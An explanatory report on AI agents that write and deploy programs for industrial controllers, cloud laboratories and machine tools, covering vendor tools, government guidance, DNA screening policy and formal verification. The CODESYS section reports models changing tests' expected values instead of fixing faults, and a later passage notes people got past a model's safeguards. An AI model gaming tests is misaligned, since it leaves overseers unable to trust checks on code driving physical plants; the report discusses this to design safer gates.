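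Rockwell's agent works similarly to an infrastructure-as-code tool. According to Rockwell Automation's *Use the AI Agent to plan and build a project*, the agent writes a plan, validates it on request and then builds the project. If it can't complete a step, it stops and gives a reason. The agent checks its own plan, so the validation is weaker than it may sound. Rockwell tells users to review the code before accepting it, and its instructions end with the finished project and don't cover downloading it to a controller.

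The setting in Rockwell Automation's *Enable Project Access* that lets the AI agent read and change a project is on by default. Switching it off affects only one project for one user, so it stays on for a colleague with the same project open. Owners therefore can't use this setting to switch the agent off for a whole site at once.

### Assistants that can reach the controller

CODESYS extended its product's reach within seven months. On 28 April 2026 it released a server for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects models to other programs. According to CODESYS's white paper, a model could read the project, write Structured Text, run the compiler and correct its own errors, but it could work only within the project. CODESYS was still planning tools for use on a live controller. A later version let users disable individual tools and logged every tool call with its parameters.

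On 19 November, CODESYS released version 1.2.0.0, which lets a model log in to a controller, download the application, start and stop it, and read, write and force variables. CODESYS says the aim is to close "the loop from code change to online test". This is useful on a test bench, where an agent can try a program, read the results and improve it without waiting for a person. On a controller connected to a plant, the same tools let text written by a model change the outputs that drive the machinery. A site that approved the April version because it could not download anything needs to review that decision.

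In the white paper, CODESYS warns that the tools write to the project immediately and that its main product offers only limited ways to undo changes, so it recommends version control. In its pilots, models sometimes guessed the parameters of a library function. When the types happened to match, the code compiled but didn't behave as the library's author had intended. CODESYS concludes that AI-generated changes are regularly too complex for human review alone and calls for high test coverage, but it also found that models tend to change a test's expected values instead of fixing the fault.

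The agent should therefore have no write access to the tests its program must pass to go further. Since 11 November, CODESYS's test software has been able to run without a user interface, so a company could run its own copy of the tests on a separate server after every change. At the SPS trade show in 2026, CODESYS told visitors that they could monitor the AI's work and step in at any time, which offers some protection, but only while an engineer is watching the screen.

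Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3 CoAgent for Operations* monitors a running machine for deviations and proposes repairs to service staff. Beckhoff also lists "direct system commands" among its possible responses. At an exhibition, Beckhoff connected a language model to the controls of a chess-playing robot, and the model turned spoken instructions into settings for the robot's path, according to Industry EMEA's *Natural language control reaches industrial motion systems*. Schneider Electric and Microsoft presented a single workflow that validates, simulates and deploys control logic, according to Technology Record's *Schneider Electric unveils agentic manufacturing capabilities powered by Microsoft Azure AI*.

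A vendor's restraint doesn't bind outside developers either. The third-party connector *tiacommander mcp* offers AI clients 230 actions in Siemens' TIA Portal, including a download to the PLC after a compile check. The pump program with the misplaced overload line would pass that check. Limits at the controller, such as the key and separate accounts for reading and downloading, protect owners more reliably because they apply to every agent and every version.

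### The guidance of December 2025

CISA, the NSA and seven partner bodies published their guidance on AI in OT before these download tools appeared, and it is more cautious than the products. The agencies place language models mostly in the business networks at levels 4 and 5, and write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. The guidance is voluntary and explicitly covers AI agents. NSA (2025) summarises one of its main points as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

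The agencies prefer that a plant push its data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no standing connection into the plant. A model can then study a year of pump data and propose new start and stop levels, but the proposal has to come back through a person or another approved route. An agent that downloads programs to controllers needs a connection into the plant, at least while it is working. CISA also advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to log the AI under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines.

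A human in the loop can't keep up with fast control. If a cycle takes 10 milliseconds and an operator needs 30 seconds to read and understand an alarm, the controller completes 3,000 cycles before the operator understands it. The agencies acknowledge this and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI actively updates control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state as points where a human can intervene. They also recommend a fallback to ordinary automation or manual control.

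For the tank, an agent could adjust the start and stop levels, while the PLC rejects any value outside 20% to 90%. A second level sensor would raise an alarm if its reading differed from the first sensor's. The tank would change from filling to cleaning only after an operator approved it. If the agent's values failed a check, the PLC would return to 30% and 80%. The model is not part of the fast control loop, and people make only the decisions that can wait for them.

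This fallback works well for a model that changes settings or logic occasionally. It isn't enough if the model has to respond in every control cycle, and CISA notes that AI systems may not meet OT's timing requirements. The fallback also has to stay usable. If staff install a larger pump and adjust only the AI system, the fallback's old levels may be wrong. Staff can lose the ability to run the plant by hand, so the agencies advise training them to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

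Thresholds produce false alarms. Under the guidance, operators can move from fixed limits to anomaly detection as they gain experience, and should compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. A monitor that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, operators receive about 526 false alarms a year, perhaps alongside two real faults, and will probably stop paying attention. A fixed limit on the water level should trip far less often, which is a good reason to keep it after installing a more sophisticated monitor.

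### Why a plant is hard to sandbox

Testing control logic for a waterworks takes a simulation built for that plant, because almost every plant has a different mix of old and new pumps and rerouted pipes. The owner has to pay for the simulation and update it after every repair, whereas a thermostat maker can build one test rig for a million identical devices.

New plants are easier because the designers already have a model. *AI orchestrated system design*, in Controls, Drives & Automation, describes a Rockwell demonstration in which AI agents and a digital twin take engineers from a validated model to a fully tested controller project before any hardware is in place. Many older plants have no such model. According to CISA, old equipment also often lacks standard data formats and computing power, and safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in data. For example, a plant that has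 never overflowed has no overflow records to test a simulation against.

Virtual controllers are adequate when the physical effects don't matter. A virtual controller could easily reveal the misplaced overload line, because that error is entirely in the logic. It would not show that closing a valve in half a second instead of five sends a pressure surge through the pipe, unless someone had modelled the pipe.

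Testing on the real plant is difficult because the tester can't always safely stop the equipment when a program misbehaves, as they could with an office computer. Stopping the cooling pump on a reactor that produces its own heat lets the temperature climb, and stopping the fans in a tunnel lets fumes build up. Whoever designs a gate or a fallback therefore has to work out the safe state for each process.

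Downloading a new program to a controller can disrupt a running process even when the program is correct. On many controllers, a full download stops the program and resets its variables. If a batch process was at step 7 with a full vessel, the new program may begin at step 1 and open the filling valve. Engineers avoid this by waiting for a planned shutdown, which may be months away. Many systems also allow an online change, which replaces part of the program while the rest keeps running, but the new logic takes over in the middle of the process. Reloading the old program after a failed change carries the same risks.

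## How laboratory protocols and machine-tool programs are run

Unlike a pump program, laboratory protocols and machine-tool programs run as jobs. Someone submits a file, an operator loads the material, and the machine works through the file once. A simulation can cover the whole run, but problems usually come from the material. The file describes only what should be on the robot's deck or the machine's table, and what is actually there depends on the operator.

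### From a protocol to a filled plate

Cloud laboratories run experiments for customers who may never visit the building. *What are Cloud Labs?* (Ireland, 2022) describes how researchers design an experiment in a web browser and software then coordinates the instruments, conveyor belts and liquid handlers. A liquid handler is a robot that moves small, measured volumes of liquid between containers, often plastic plates with 96 wells.

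The customer first writes a specification in the provider's own format. Emerald Cloud Lab has its Symbolic Lab Language and Ginkgo Bioworks has software called Catalyst, so moving a protocol from one to the other means rewriting it. Owners of a robot from Opentrons, which makes small liquid handlers, can write protocols in the programming language Python. A protocol that puts coloured water into a plate could contain this line:

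```python
pipette.transfer(100, reservoir["A1"], plate["B1"])
```

The line moves 100 microlitres, about two drops, from compartment A1 of a reservoir to well B1 of a plate. The robot's software expands it into a series of movements that pick up a clean tip, draw in the liquid, travel to the plate, release the liquid and drop the tip. The line contains no coordinates. The software calculates them from the plate's listed dimensions and that robot's calibration, so a correct line can cause a collision if the plate actually loaded is a different make with taller walls.

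A cloud laboratory has many customers, so a scheduler assigns each step to an instrument and a time. If a sample must reach the next instrument within ten minutes, the scheduler has to reserve both instruments before the first step starts. The Guardian reported in 2022 that at the company Strateos, conveyor belts carried samples to the right group of instruments and robot arms loaded them. A plate reader may then measure the colour or brightness of each well, and the customer downloads the data.

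People still do some of the work. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) note in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, an analysis for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that robots do not yet exist for every technique. They add that remote monitoring does not replace a person at the bench, who can notice a mistake early.

### What simulation misses in a protocol

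Before the run, software can go through the protocol without moving the robot. This catches a reference to well B13 on a plate with 12 columns, two plates in the same position, or a protocol that runs out of tips halfway. The software can also print every step in order, which is easier to review than the code.

Suppose the operator fills compartment A1 with blue water instead of yellow. The simulation shows no fault, the robot makes every movement correctly and reports success, and every well contains the wrong liquid. If the operator puts the plate in back to front, the liquid meant for well B1 lands in G12. The simulation would also fail to detect an empty compartment or a forgotten lid.

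Laboratories can catch some of these mistakes with sensors. A barcode reader confirms that the right bottle is in place, but not that it contains the right liquid. Some robots can detect whether a well contains liquid, but not which liquid. A control well, where the correct result is known in advance, reveals a wrong reagent, but only after the run has used up the samples. If a sample is scarce, it is worth running the protocol once with water first and watching for mistakes. Researchers have also tested guard programs that monitor a robot while an agent directs it.

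The file can also change after the simulation. According to Brockmann and colleagues, many cloud laboratories supply data in near-real time, and the customer can often adjust the experiment or send more instructions. A language model may also change the inputs between cycles, as in the project where GPT-5 helped direct thousands of protein experiments at Ginkgo. Simulating one version of a protocol provides no evidence about later revisions, so the gate has to check every version.

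### Screening customers and experiments

A protocol can make a dangerous product without causing a collision, or break a robot arm while making a harmless one. Checking its purpose therefore requires different information from checking whether it will run safely on the machine, and passing one check is no evidence that the protocol would pass the other.

In customer screening, the provider establishes who is ordering and whether that person has a plausible reason to. In experiment screening, it examines what the protocol would make or alter. Brockmann and colleagues report that at least some cloud laboratories have introduced experiment screening. Customers generally have to give personal details, an affiliation and payment information, but it is unclear how much of this a provider can verify. Providers also have few warning signs to look for beyond lists of known pathogens, toxins and chemical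 precursors, particularly when the work involves something new.

Agents weaken customer screening further. The provider may vet the account holder once, but the account holder's agent can then submit protocols for years. Experiment screening would have to cover each of those protocols, including small revisions.

A failed customer check doesn't prove bad intent either. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people had got past safeguards in its models, including regional access restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not assert that they intended harm.

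### Export controls on a remote experiment

Export licences are an older way for governments to check what something will be used for. The Australia Group, an informal body of 43 participants including the EU, coordinates controls on materials, equipment and knowledge that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. Brockmann and colleagues worked through a cloud-laboratory job to see where these controls apply.

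Export controls apply most clearly to physical goods. A customer who sends a listed chemical or pathogen to a laboratory abroad may need a licence, and so may the laboratory if it ships a listed product back. An exporter can also need a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, or the authorities have warned, that the item may be destined for a weapons programme.

Licensing officers have a reasonably clear rule for parcels, but the instructions and data are harder to classify and have to be judged case by case. The customer's encoded instructions could count as controlled technology, though Brockmann and colleagues consider this unlikely. Interim data and final results could count too, but much of this work is early research and may fall under an exemption for basic science. States also disagree on whether letting a foreign customer use controlled software through a website is an export.

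An automated laboratory records every action, which helps investigators afterwards. In many states, however, a prosecutor must prove that the exporter intended the violation, and a log of robot movements is poor evidence of intent. Brockmann and colleagues also stress that a cloud laboratory could help with only the development and testing steps of a weapons programme. Producing an agent at scale and turning it into a weapon would remain major obstacles.

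### How large the sector is

How much these gaps matter depends partly on how many such laboratories there are, and estimates vary widely. The writer Rob Reid put the number at "dozens, maybe a hundred" on Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense*. RAND, a US research organisation, identified 15 cloud-laboratory organisations worldwide in a 2025 survey. Most of those appear to be internal platforms, and only a handful, chiefly Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo, have sold remote access to outside scientists.

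The handful is the better figure for judging misuse by strangers, since a stranger can't order from a company's internal platform. New customers also have to talk at length with the provider's staff, and contracts at Emerald reportedly start above $250,000 a year. In those conversations, staff in effect review the customer's purpose, but they do so for commercial reasons, and that review would disappear if a provider made signing up as easy as opening an email account.

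In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) announced that their organisation, the non-profit Sentinel Bio, was starting a programme on automated laboratories and contract research organisations, whose staff run experiments for customers. They regard DNA order screening as one of the most mature safeguards in the field, and the US government has now acted on it.

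### US policy since November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The standards institute NIST will test the screening programs. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

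The policy covers the use of benchtop machines as well as their sale. The machine must reject any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This requirement deliberately builds an execution gate into the equipment. Recipients who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

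王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, collected reactions from experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to take back old ones but doesn't require them to. Monrad and colleagues wrote that, as far as they could tell, nobody was working full-time on securing these machines.

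NTI notes that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, which is its largest gap. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to all suppliers, drawing on bills already before both chambers. According to the Congressional Research Service, no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties, apart from a programme for certain dangerous agents and toxins.

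The policy also imposes duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not on the developers of AI models. Checking at that point seems sensible, since a designed sequence can do nothing until somebody makes it. But the policy only governs what a laboratory buys, so a cloud laboratory that wants to screen the protocols its customers submit still has to decide for itself how.

### From a drawing to a turning motor

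A milling machine cuts a part by moving a spinning cutter through metal, wood or plastic. An engineer draws the part in design software, and a second program calculates the toolpath, the route the cutter has to follow. The route depends on the cutter as well as the drawing, since the center of a 6 mm wide cutter has to stay 3 mm outside the edge it is cutting. A program called a post-processor then translates the toolpath into the machine's dialect of G-code.

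American Machinist's *The Future of Machining* describes models that pick out holes and pockets in a drawing, propose how to cut them, and look for collisions in the finished code. An agent could carry out the whole sequence and prepare a package for a person to review. Models can also write G-code directly, and researchers have used benchmarks to measure how well they do it.

These five lines cut a groove 1 mm deep and 40 mm long:

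```
G21 G90 G54       (use millimetres, measured from the part's zero point)
M3 S2000          (spin the cutter at 2,000 turns a minute)
G0 X10 Y10 Z25    (move at full speed to a point 25 mm above the part)
G1 Z-1 F100       (go down to 1 mm below the surface at 100 mm a minute)
G1 X50 F300       (cut in a straight line to X = 50 at 300 mm a minute)
```

The text in brackets is for human readers, and the controller ignores it. A complete program would also select the cutter, allow for its length, and raise and stop it at the end.

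The last line takes eight seconds. The controller divides it into many intermediate positions and drives the motor through them. If the motor turns a screw that moves the table 5 mm per turn, the motor makes eight turns, one each second. A sensor reports the actual position, and the controller corrects any difference. If the difference grows too large, the controller stops the machine. Stopping can limit the damage from a collision, but it happens only after the cutter has hit something.

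These lines are hard to review for two reasons. First, `G1` moves the cutter at a set speed, while `G0` moves it as fast as the machine can. Changing `G1` to `G0` in the last line leaves a valid program that drives the cutter through solid material at full speed. Second, `G54` refers to a zero point that the operator measures and stores in the machine. If the operator sets it 10 mm too low, the cutter goes 11 mm deep, and a reviewer can't detect the error by reading the file.

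### When a clamp has moved

Clamps hold the part to the table. Suppose the plan puts a clamp at X = 60, well past the end of the groove, but the operator has a shorter piece of metal and moves the clamp to X = 45. The program is still correct, but a cutter 6 mm wide touches the clamp when its centre reaches X = 42, 6.4 seconds into the last line.

| Check | How it works | Effect on the moved clamp |
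|---|---|---|
| Toolpath simulation | Software runs the program against a model of the machine, part and clamps | None; the model still has the clamp at X = 60 |
| Dry run | The machine makes the movements without cutting, often with the cutter raised | Finds the clamp only if it is taller than the gap |
| Single-block mode | The machine runs one line, then waits for the operator to press a button | Gives the operator time to look before the last line starts |
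| Feed hold | A button stops the cutter's travel | Prevents the collision if the operator presses it in time |
| Limit switch | A switch stops the machine at the end of its travel | None; the clamp is inside the normal working area |

Single-block mode offers limited protection here because it pauses the machine only between program lines, and the collision happens partway through one. To prevent it, the operator has to notice before running the line that the movement is 40 mm long and that the clamp is in the way.

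Feed hold depends on speed. An operator who needs half a second to react lets the cutter travel another 2.5 mm at 300 mm a minute. At 20 metres a minute, a plausible full speed, it travels 167 mm, so the button is of little use. Operators therefore usually slow down the fast movements when they run a program for the first time. (Feed hold normally leaves the cutter spinning, so it doesn't make the machine safe to reach into.)

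These checks protect the first part better than later ones. Once a program has worked, the operator switches off single-block mode and may leave to load another machine, with nobody watching if a clamp slips. An agent can also change a proven program, which makes it untested again. American Machinist expects agents to adjust the process automatically when tools wear or quality drifts. A shop that allows this should set bounds for each adjustment and treat anything outside them as a new program that needs its own cautious first run.

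A touch probe, a sensor that locates the part by contact, would detect if the part had shifted, but it would detect a clamp only if someone had programmed it to check for one.

### Printers that reject firearm files

Desktop 3D printers also commonly run G-code, though they build parts up from plastic instead of cutting material away. None of the shop-floor checks covers what the finished part is for, but two US states now want printers to check this.

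New York passed the first such law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. A group of experts will study standards for software that detects firearm designs. The requirement for printers would not begin until 2029, or later if the group finds the technology is not yet feasible, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026).

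California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar bill, AB 2047, on 26 September. An earlier version, in the California Senate's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*, would have required manufacturers to attest by March 2029 that their printers complied. Amendments removed the fixed deadlines, according to Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*. The state must now wait for ASTM International, a standards organisation, to publish a standard for blocking technology. Fabbaloo's *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision* describes a waiting period until July 2027 and, if a standard appears, another 24 months for the state to write its guidance. Manufacturers then get more time to comply, and existing printers are exempt.

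According to 3D Printing Industry, the May version of the California bill defines technical measures that keep a printer from starting a job until the file has passed a check. The software would compare every design with a library of firearm parts and reject close matches. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells shape-matching software, told the Associated Press that the method is mature and ready for this use.

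Supporters of AB 2047 want to stop guns that have no serial number and need no background check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, argues in *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026) that the law stops such weapons "at the source". Police nationwide reported about 1,600 privately made crime guns to the federal government in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to ABC News, but that count doesn't separate printed guns from other home-made ones. In California, recoveries of untraceable guns had already fallen 37% since 2021, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). These figures show that home-made guns are a problem, but not how much a printer check would reduce it.

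Critics doubt that the check can work. Stevenson accepts that software could recognise particular shapes but considers it basically impossible to stop every weapon (*Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws*, 2026). Even Bill Decker, whose Association of 3D Printing supports the legislation, told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work" and called it mostly a political statement. The digital-rights group EFF also objects on grounds of privacy, free speech and consumer rights (*We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme*, 2026). California's law may also be challenged in court. It is one of ten gun laws that Newsom signed together, and Zinshteyn expects constitutional challenges to some of them (*Newsom signs new gun control laws*, 2026).

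Wrongly blocked jobs could be the bigger everyday problem. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, warns that the software could mistake ordinary machine parts for gun components. The world has more than 3 million 3D printers. If each ran one job a day and the software blocked one harmless job in 1,000, it would stop about 3,000 of them every day. Requiring a closer match to a firearm part before blocking a job would reduce that number but let more real firearm parts through.

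The critics have the stronger technical case for now. Both laws depend on a standard or a feasibility finding that doesn't exist yet, which partly confirms the critics' point. The rule for benchtop DNA machines also relies on screening, but with more support, because NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening programs, and suppliers must verify who is buying. By contrast, anyone can buy a 3D printer for a few hundred dollars, and its software would have to judge a part's purpose from little more than its shape.

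## What can be proved about a machine program before it runs

A program's temperatures, distances and timings are easier to check than the purpose of the part it prints. Software can sometimes prove, before a program runs, that no command will break a given limit. Such a proof covers every possible case, including those nobody has tested. How much can be proved depends mainly on the form of the text.

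### A bounds check on a heater

The simplest proof is the bounds check. Suppose a program yields a list of operations, each of which sends a value *v* to a device at a time *t*. The device has a lower limit *L*, an upper limit *U* and a maximum rate of change *R*. The list passes if every operation meets two conditions:

- *L* ≤ *v* ≤ *U*
- |*v* − *v′*| ≤ *R* × (*t* − *t′*), where *v′* is the previous value for the same device and *t′* is its time

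Take a heater with limits of 20 and 80 °C and a maximum change of 5 °C per minute. It starts at a set point of 20 °C, and the program contains three commands:

| Minute | Set point | Between 20 and 80 °C? | Change per minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 °C | Yes | 4 °C | Pass |
| 15 | 70 °C | Yes | 3 °C | Pass |
| 16 | 78 °C | Yes | 8 °C | Fail |

The third command's target temperature is permitted, but its heating rate is too high. A gate should reject the whole program. If it only skipped the third command, the heater would run a shorter program that nobody had written or reviewed.

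The check takes little computation, but its result depends on the starting value. If the heater is already set to 75 °C when the program starts, the first command lowers the setting by 7 °C per minute and fails the check. The check also limits only the commands, so if the sensor slips out of the water, the heater can still boil the tank while every command stays within bounds.

### From programs to lists

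A configuration file already contains the values to check, but a checker may have to run a general program to find out which commands it sends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever finishes. For the same reason, no checker can always tell whether a program will set a heater to 500 °C. If we add a last line that sets the heater to 500 °C to a program that never touches it, the new program sends that command only if everything before that line finishes. A checker that was always right about the heater could therefore decide whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

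Real machines have finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through all their states, but one kilobyte of memory already has 2⁸¹⁹² states. In practice, a checker needs a third answer, "don't know". A gate can reject any program that gets this answer, though it will then also reject some safe programs. This matters less when the author is an agent, which can quickly rewrite the program in a simpler form.

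The alternative is to restrict the format. In a G-code file without loops, each line runs at most once, so software can write out every movement in advance. (Many machine tools also accept G-code with variables and loops, and a gate has to reject those features to keep this advantage.) A plate layout, which lists the contents of each well, is simpler still. The five kinds of machine text run roughly from the least to the most expressive:

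| Text | What it can express | What software can establish beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud configuration | A desired end state | Most of the changes, except values the cloud company assigns later |
| G-code without loops | A fixed sequence of movements | Every commanded position and speed |
| PLC program | Logic that repeats indefinitely in a fixed memory | Whether stated rules hold for all inputs, if the program isn't too complex |
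| Laboratory protocol in Python | Anything a general program can do, including reacting to measurements | Every step, if nothing depends on a measurement; otherwise often only some of the paths |
| Firmware | A general program with direct access to the hardware | Selected properties of selected parts |

This order ranks only the difficulty of proof, and something easy to check can still be dangerous. A configuration file, for example, can delete a database. The order also suggests a sensible division of work, in which an engineer writes and verifies the program with the loops once and the model supplies only a table of values for it.

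### Twenty measurements and a million paths

A laboratory protocol often has to react to its measurements. For example, it might measure the colour of a well and add more dye if the well is too pale. Each such yes-or-no measurement can double the number of paths through the program, so *m* measurements give up to 2ᵐ paths. With 20 measurements there are up to 1,048,576 paths, and a simulator that takes one second per path would need about 12 days to try them all. With 30 measurements it would need about 34 years.

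A checker can avoid the worst case if the branches don't affect each other. If the robot treats each of 20 wells separately, the checker can examine two cases per well, or 40 in total. It can't do this when the wells share something, such as a bottle of dye that might run out after the fifteenth correction.

### Model checking a control program

PLC programs branch in every cycle and repeat indefinitely. Model checkers handle the resulting states by analyzing many at once instead of one by one.

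*ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a tool that represents a PLC program as an endless loop, with one pass for each PLC cycle. At the start of each cycle, the inputs can take any value, while the program's memory carries over from the previous cycle. The engineer adds a rule that must hold in every cycle. A bounded check looks for violations only in the first *k* cycles. An unbounded proof also shows that if the rule holds for any *k* cycles in a row, it must hold in the next one.

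For the pump that fills a tank, the rule could be that the motor never runs while it is overloaded. In the correct program, the motor runs only when `Run` is true, and the overload line sets `Run` to false after all the lines that could set it to true. The rule therefore holds at the end of every cycle, whatever happened before. In the version with the misplaced line, the checker would return a counterexample: a tank below 30%, a working sensor, automatic mode and an overloaded motor.

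The number of possible combinations of inputs and settings is a poor guide to how hard a program is to check. Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, checked part of the system that keeps people away from the beam in one of CERN's particle accelerators. One function had about 2¹⁸⁴⁶ combinations, and CERN's tool PLCverif proved the required rule for all 16 safety chains in 41 seconds. But it could not handle some other functions in the project, which had many more inputs and settings.

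Timers are a common cause of such failures because each one adds a number to the program's memory. Dantas and colleagues compared their tool with nuXmv, an established model checker, on four small programs, each in a safe and a faulty version. With two timer or counter values, nuXmv took 85 to 107 seconds, and with eight it had not finished after 120 seconds. The new tool took less than 0.2 seconds in every case. It handles a timer's 32,768 possible values in a single formula. The largest program had only 21 rungs, the rows of a ladder diagram, so the comparison is encouraging but doesn't show how the tool would perform on a program for a whole plant.

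### What model checking has found and what it costs

Model checking has a good record in industries that can afford it. Pakonen's *Model-Checking I&C Logics* reports 66 confirmed design issues in Finnish nuclear projects between 2008 and 2020. *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation of nuclear instrumentation* describes 21 faults from the same industry that could have activated equipment without a reason. Testers easily miss such faults because they usually check that a pump starts when it should and have no list of all the occasions when it shouldn't.

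Preparing the check takes most of the effort. According to *PLCverif* (2022), the two main obstacles to wider use are that the mathematical model is difficult to write and that some programs have too many states. CERN's tool now automates much of the work of writing the model, but people still have to supply the rules and any missing parts.

In *A Verification-Aware Pipeline for Programmable Logic Controllers*, Salari, Enoiu and colleagues verified 13 program units from a train's brake system. Each took 21.5 to 32.2 seconds, which is fast enough to repeat after every edit. But the researchers chose units that suited the tool, leaving out those with hidden vendor code or precise decimal arithmetic. They modelled only six units in full, simplified another six, and replaced the last with a summary of its requirements. Their timer model records only whether a timer has expired, so the proofs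 can't show how long a brake signal waits.

A language model drafted the rules for the brake study, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Many early versions failed. Drafting is a good use for a model, but the agent that writes the control program shouldn't be able to change the rules, any more than the tests. (Researchers also use model checkers to score PLC code that language models write.)

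A plant can hire outside specialists to verify its program. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how CERN checked the complete program that controls access to radiation areas at GSI, a German accelerator centre. One team wrote the requirements, a second wrote the program and a third verified it. The program used functions whose code Siemens keeps hidden, so the verifiers had to rebuild them from the manual and from simulations. One of these took about 100 lines. The rebuilt version matches the original in the scenarios they simulated, but this does not prove that the two are identical. CERN now supplies the rebuilt functions with its tool, so they can be reused.

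### Proving that a cutter misses the clamp

In *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs*, Lee (2026) proposes a way to check whether a machine tool's cutter will ever enter space that something else occupies. The method uses separation logic, which computer scientists developed to reason about computer memory. This logic has an operator that joins two statements only if they concern parts of memory that don't overlap. Lee divides the machine's working space into small cubes and treats each cube as a memory address. Each cube is either empty or belongs to the tool, the workpiece or a fixture such as a clamp.

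For each movement, a first program lists the cubes that the cutter will pass through. The user also supplies a safety margin to pad the cutter. The prover then applies a different rule to each command:

- For `G0`, the fast movement, every cube on the way must be empty. The machine's axes may not move in step, so the list covers the whole box between start and end.
- For `G1`, the cutting movement, each cube must be empty or part of the workpiece. The cubes that the cutter removes count as empty from then on.

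The proof fails if the tool and a clamp are assigned the same cube. In the groove program, the cutter's centre moves from X = 10 to X = 50. The cutter is 6 mm wide, so with a 2 mm margin on each side, its cubes cover X = 5 to X = 55. A clamp can therefore sit at X = 60 but not at X = 45. However, the user supplies the clamp's position, so the prover, like a toolpath simulation, cannot detect that an operator has moved the clamp.

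Lee worked through the single-tool method only in one dimension. In the main example, a tool with no width moves along 11 positions and cuts the workpiece at positions 4 to 6. The program fails the check because a fast movement would then take the tool into a clamp at positions 8 and 9. The margin must also allow for rounding, because the method approximates a sloping line by a chain of nearby cubes, and the real cutter can clip a cube outside the chain.

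In a second paper, *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026), Lee connects the prover to a language model. When a proof fails, the model receives the line number and coordinates of the conflict and writes a new path. Lee also wrote software that reads shapes from design files. It found 139 surfaces on a standard test part from NIST. The paper's example treats one of the part's curved surfaces as a clamp. In a workshop, someone would have to describe the clamps separately, because a part's design file doesn't normally include them.

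The second paper concludes that the loop guarantees physical safety without human validation, but it describes experimental validation as ongoing. It reports no cutting test and no trial in which a model repaired a program. The number of cubes could also be a problem, since a working space of 500 by 400 by 300 mm contains 60 million at 1 mm resolution and 60 billion at 0.1 mm. For a program without loops, the result would be close to that of an ordinary collision simulation with a safety margin, so calling it a "proof" overstates the advance so far.

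### Operating limits for a laboratory

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for laboratories that AI systems direct, uses the term "syntax-to-safety gap" for the general problem that a command can be valid in form but dangerous to carry out. The framework first addresses this with an operating domain, a set of limits on the state of the whole laboratory. Like the heater check, its chemistry example limits both the reactor's temperature and how fast it changes. It also keeps vessels below 80% of their rated bursting pressure and requires any two materials in contact to be compatible.

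A second layer acts while the equipment runs, changing the AI system's command only as much as needed to keep the laboratory within its limits. For a reactor with maximum temperature *T*max, the temperature *T* may rise no faster than γ × (*T*max − *T*), where γ is a constant chosen by the designer. With a maximum of 80 °C and γ = 0.1 per minute, the reactor may warm by 2 °C per minute at 60 °C, but only 0.2 °C per minute at 78 °C. The permitted rate falls to zero at the limit, so the temperature never crosses it.

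That conclusion is a mathematical result that holds if the equations describe the reactor correctly and the cooling is strong enough. *Safe-SDL* argues, but has not yet demonstrated, that the framework makes real laboratories safer. It cites tests in which language models failed to recognise laboratory hazards, which show that a laboratory needs checks but don't show that the framework's checks work. In its main case, a simulator predicts that adding a catalyst all at once would heat a reactor to 300 °C, and the system makes the AI planner add it over 30 minutes instead. The paper calls this a documented intervention but gives no measurements from the reactor. It also defines useful measures, such as how often the system blocks a safe operation, but reports no values for them and leaves deployment results to later versions.

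### Missing rules and missing parts of the world

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof shows only that a program follows the stated rules in a model of the world. The published cases support this objection.

A check can fail because the rule is wrong, even when the program is right. In the CERN project, one check failed because the written specification lacked a variable, while another exposed a real fault in the program that releases access keys. Dantas and colleagues tested a program that runs motor A, waits, and then switches to motor B. The program passed a rule that forbade both motors to run together, but the tool found that it violated a second rule, which forbade motor B to run while motor A was off. Together, the two rules never allow motor B to run, so the mistake is more likely in the second rule than in the program, though Dantas and colleagues call the violation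 a real safety defect.

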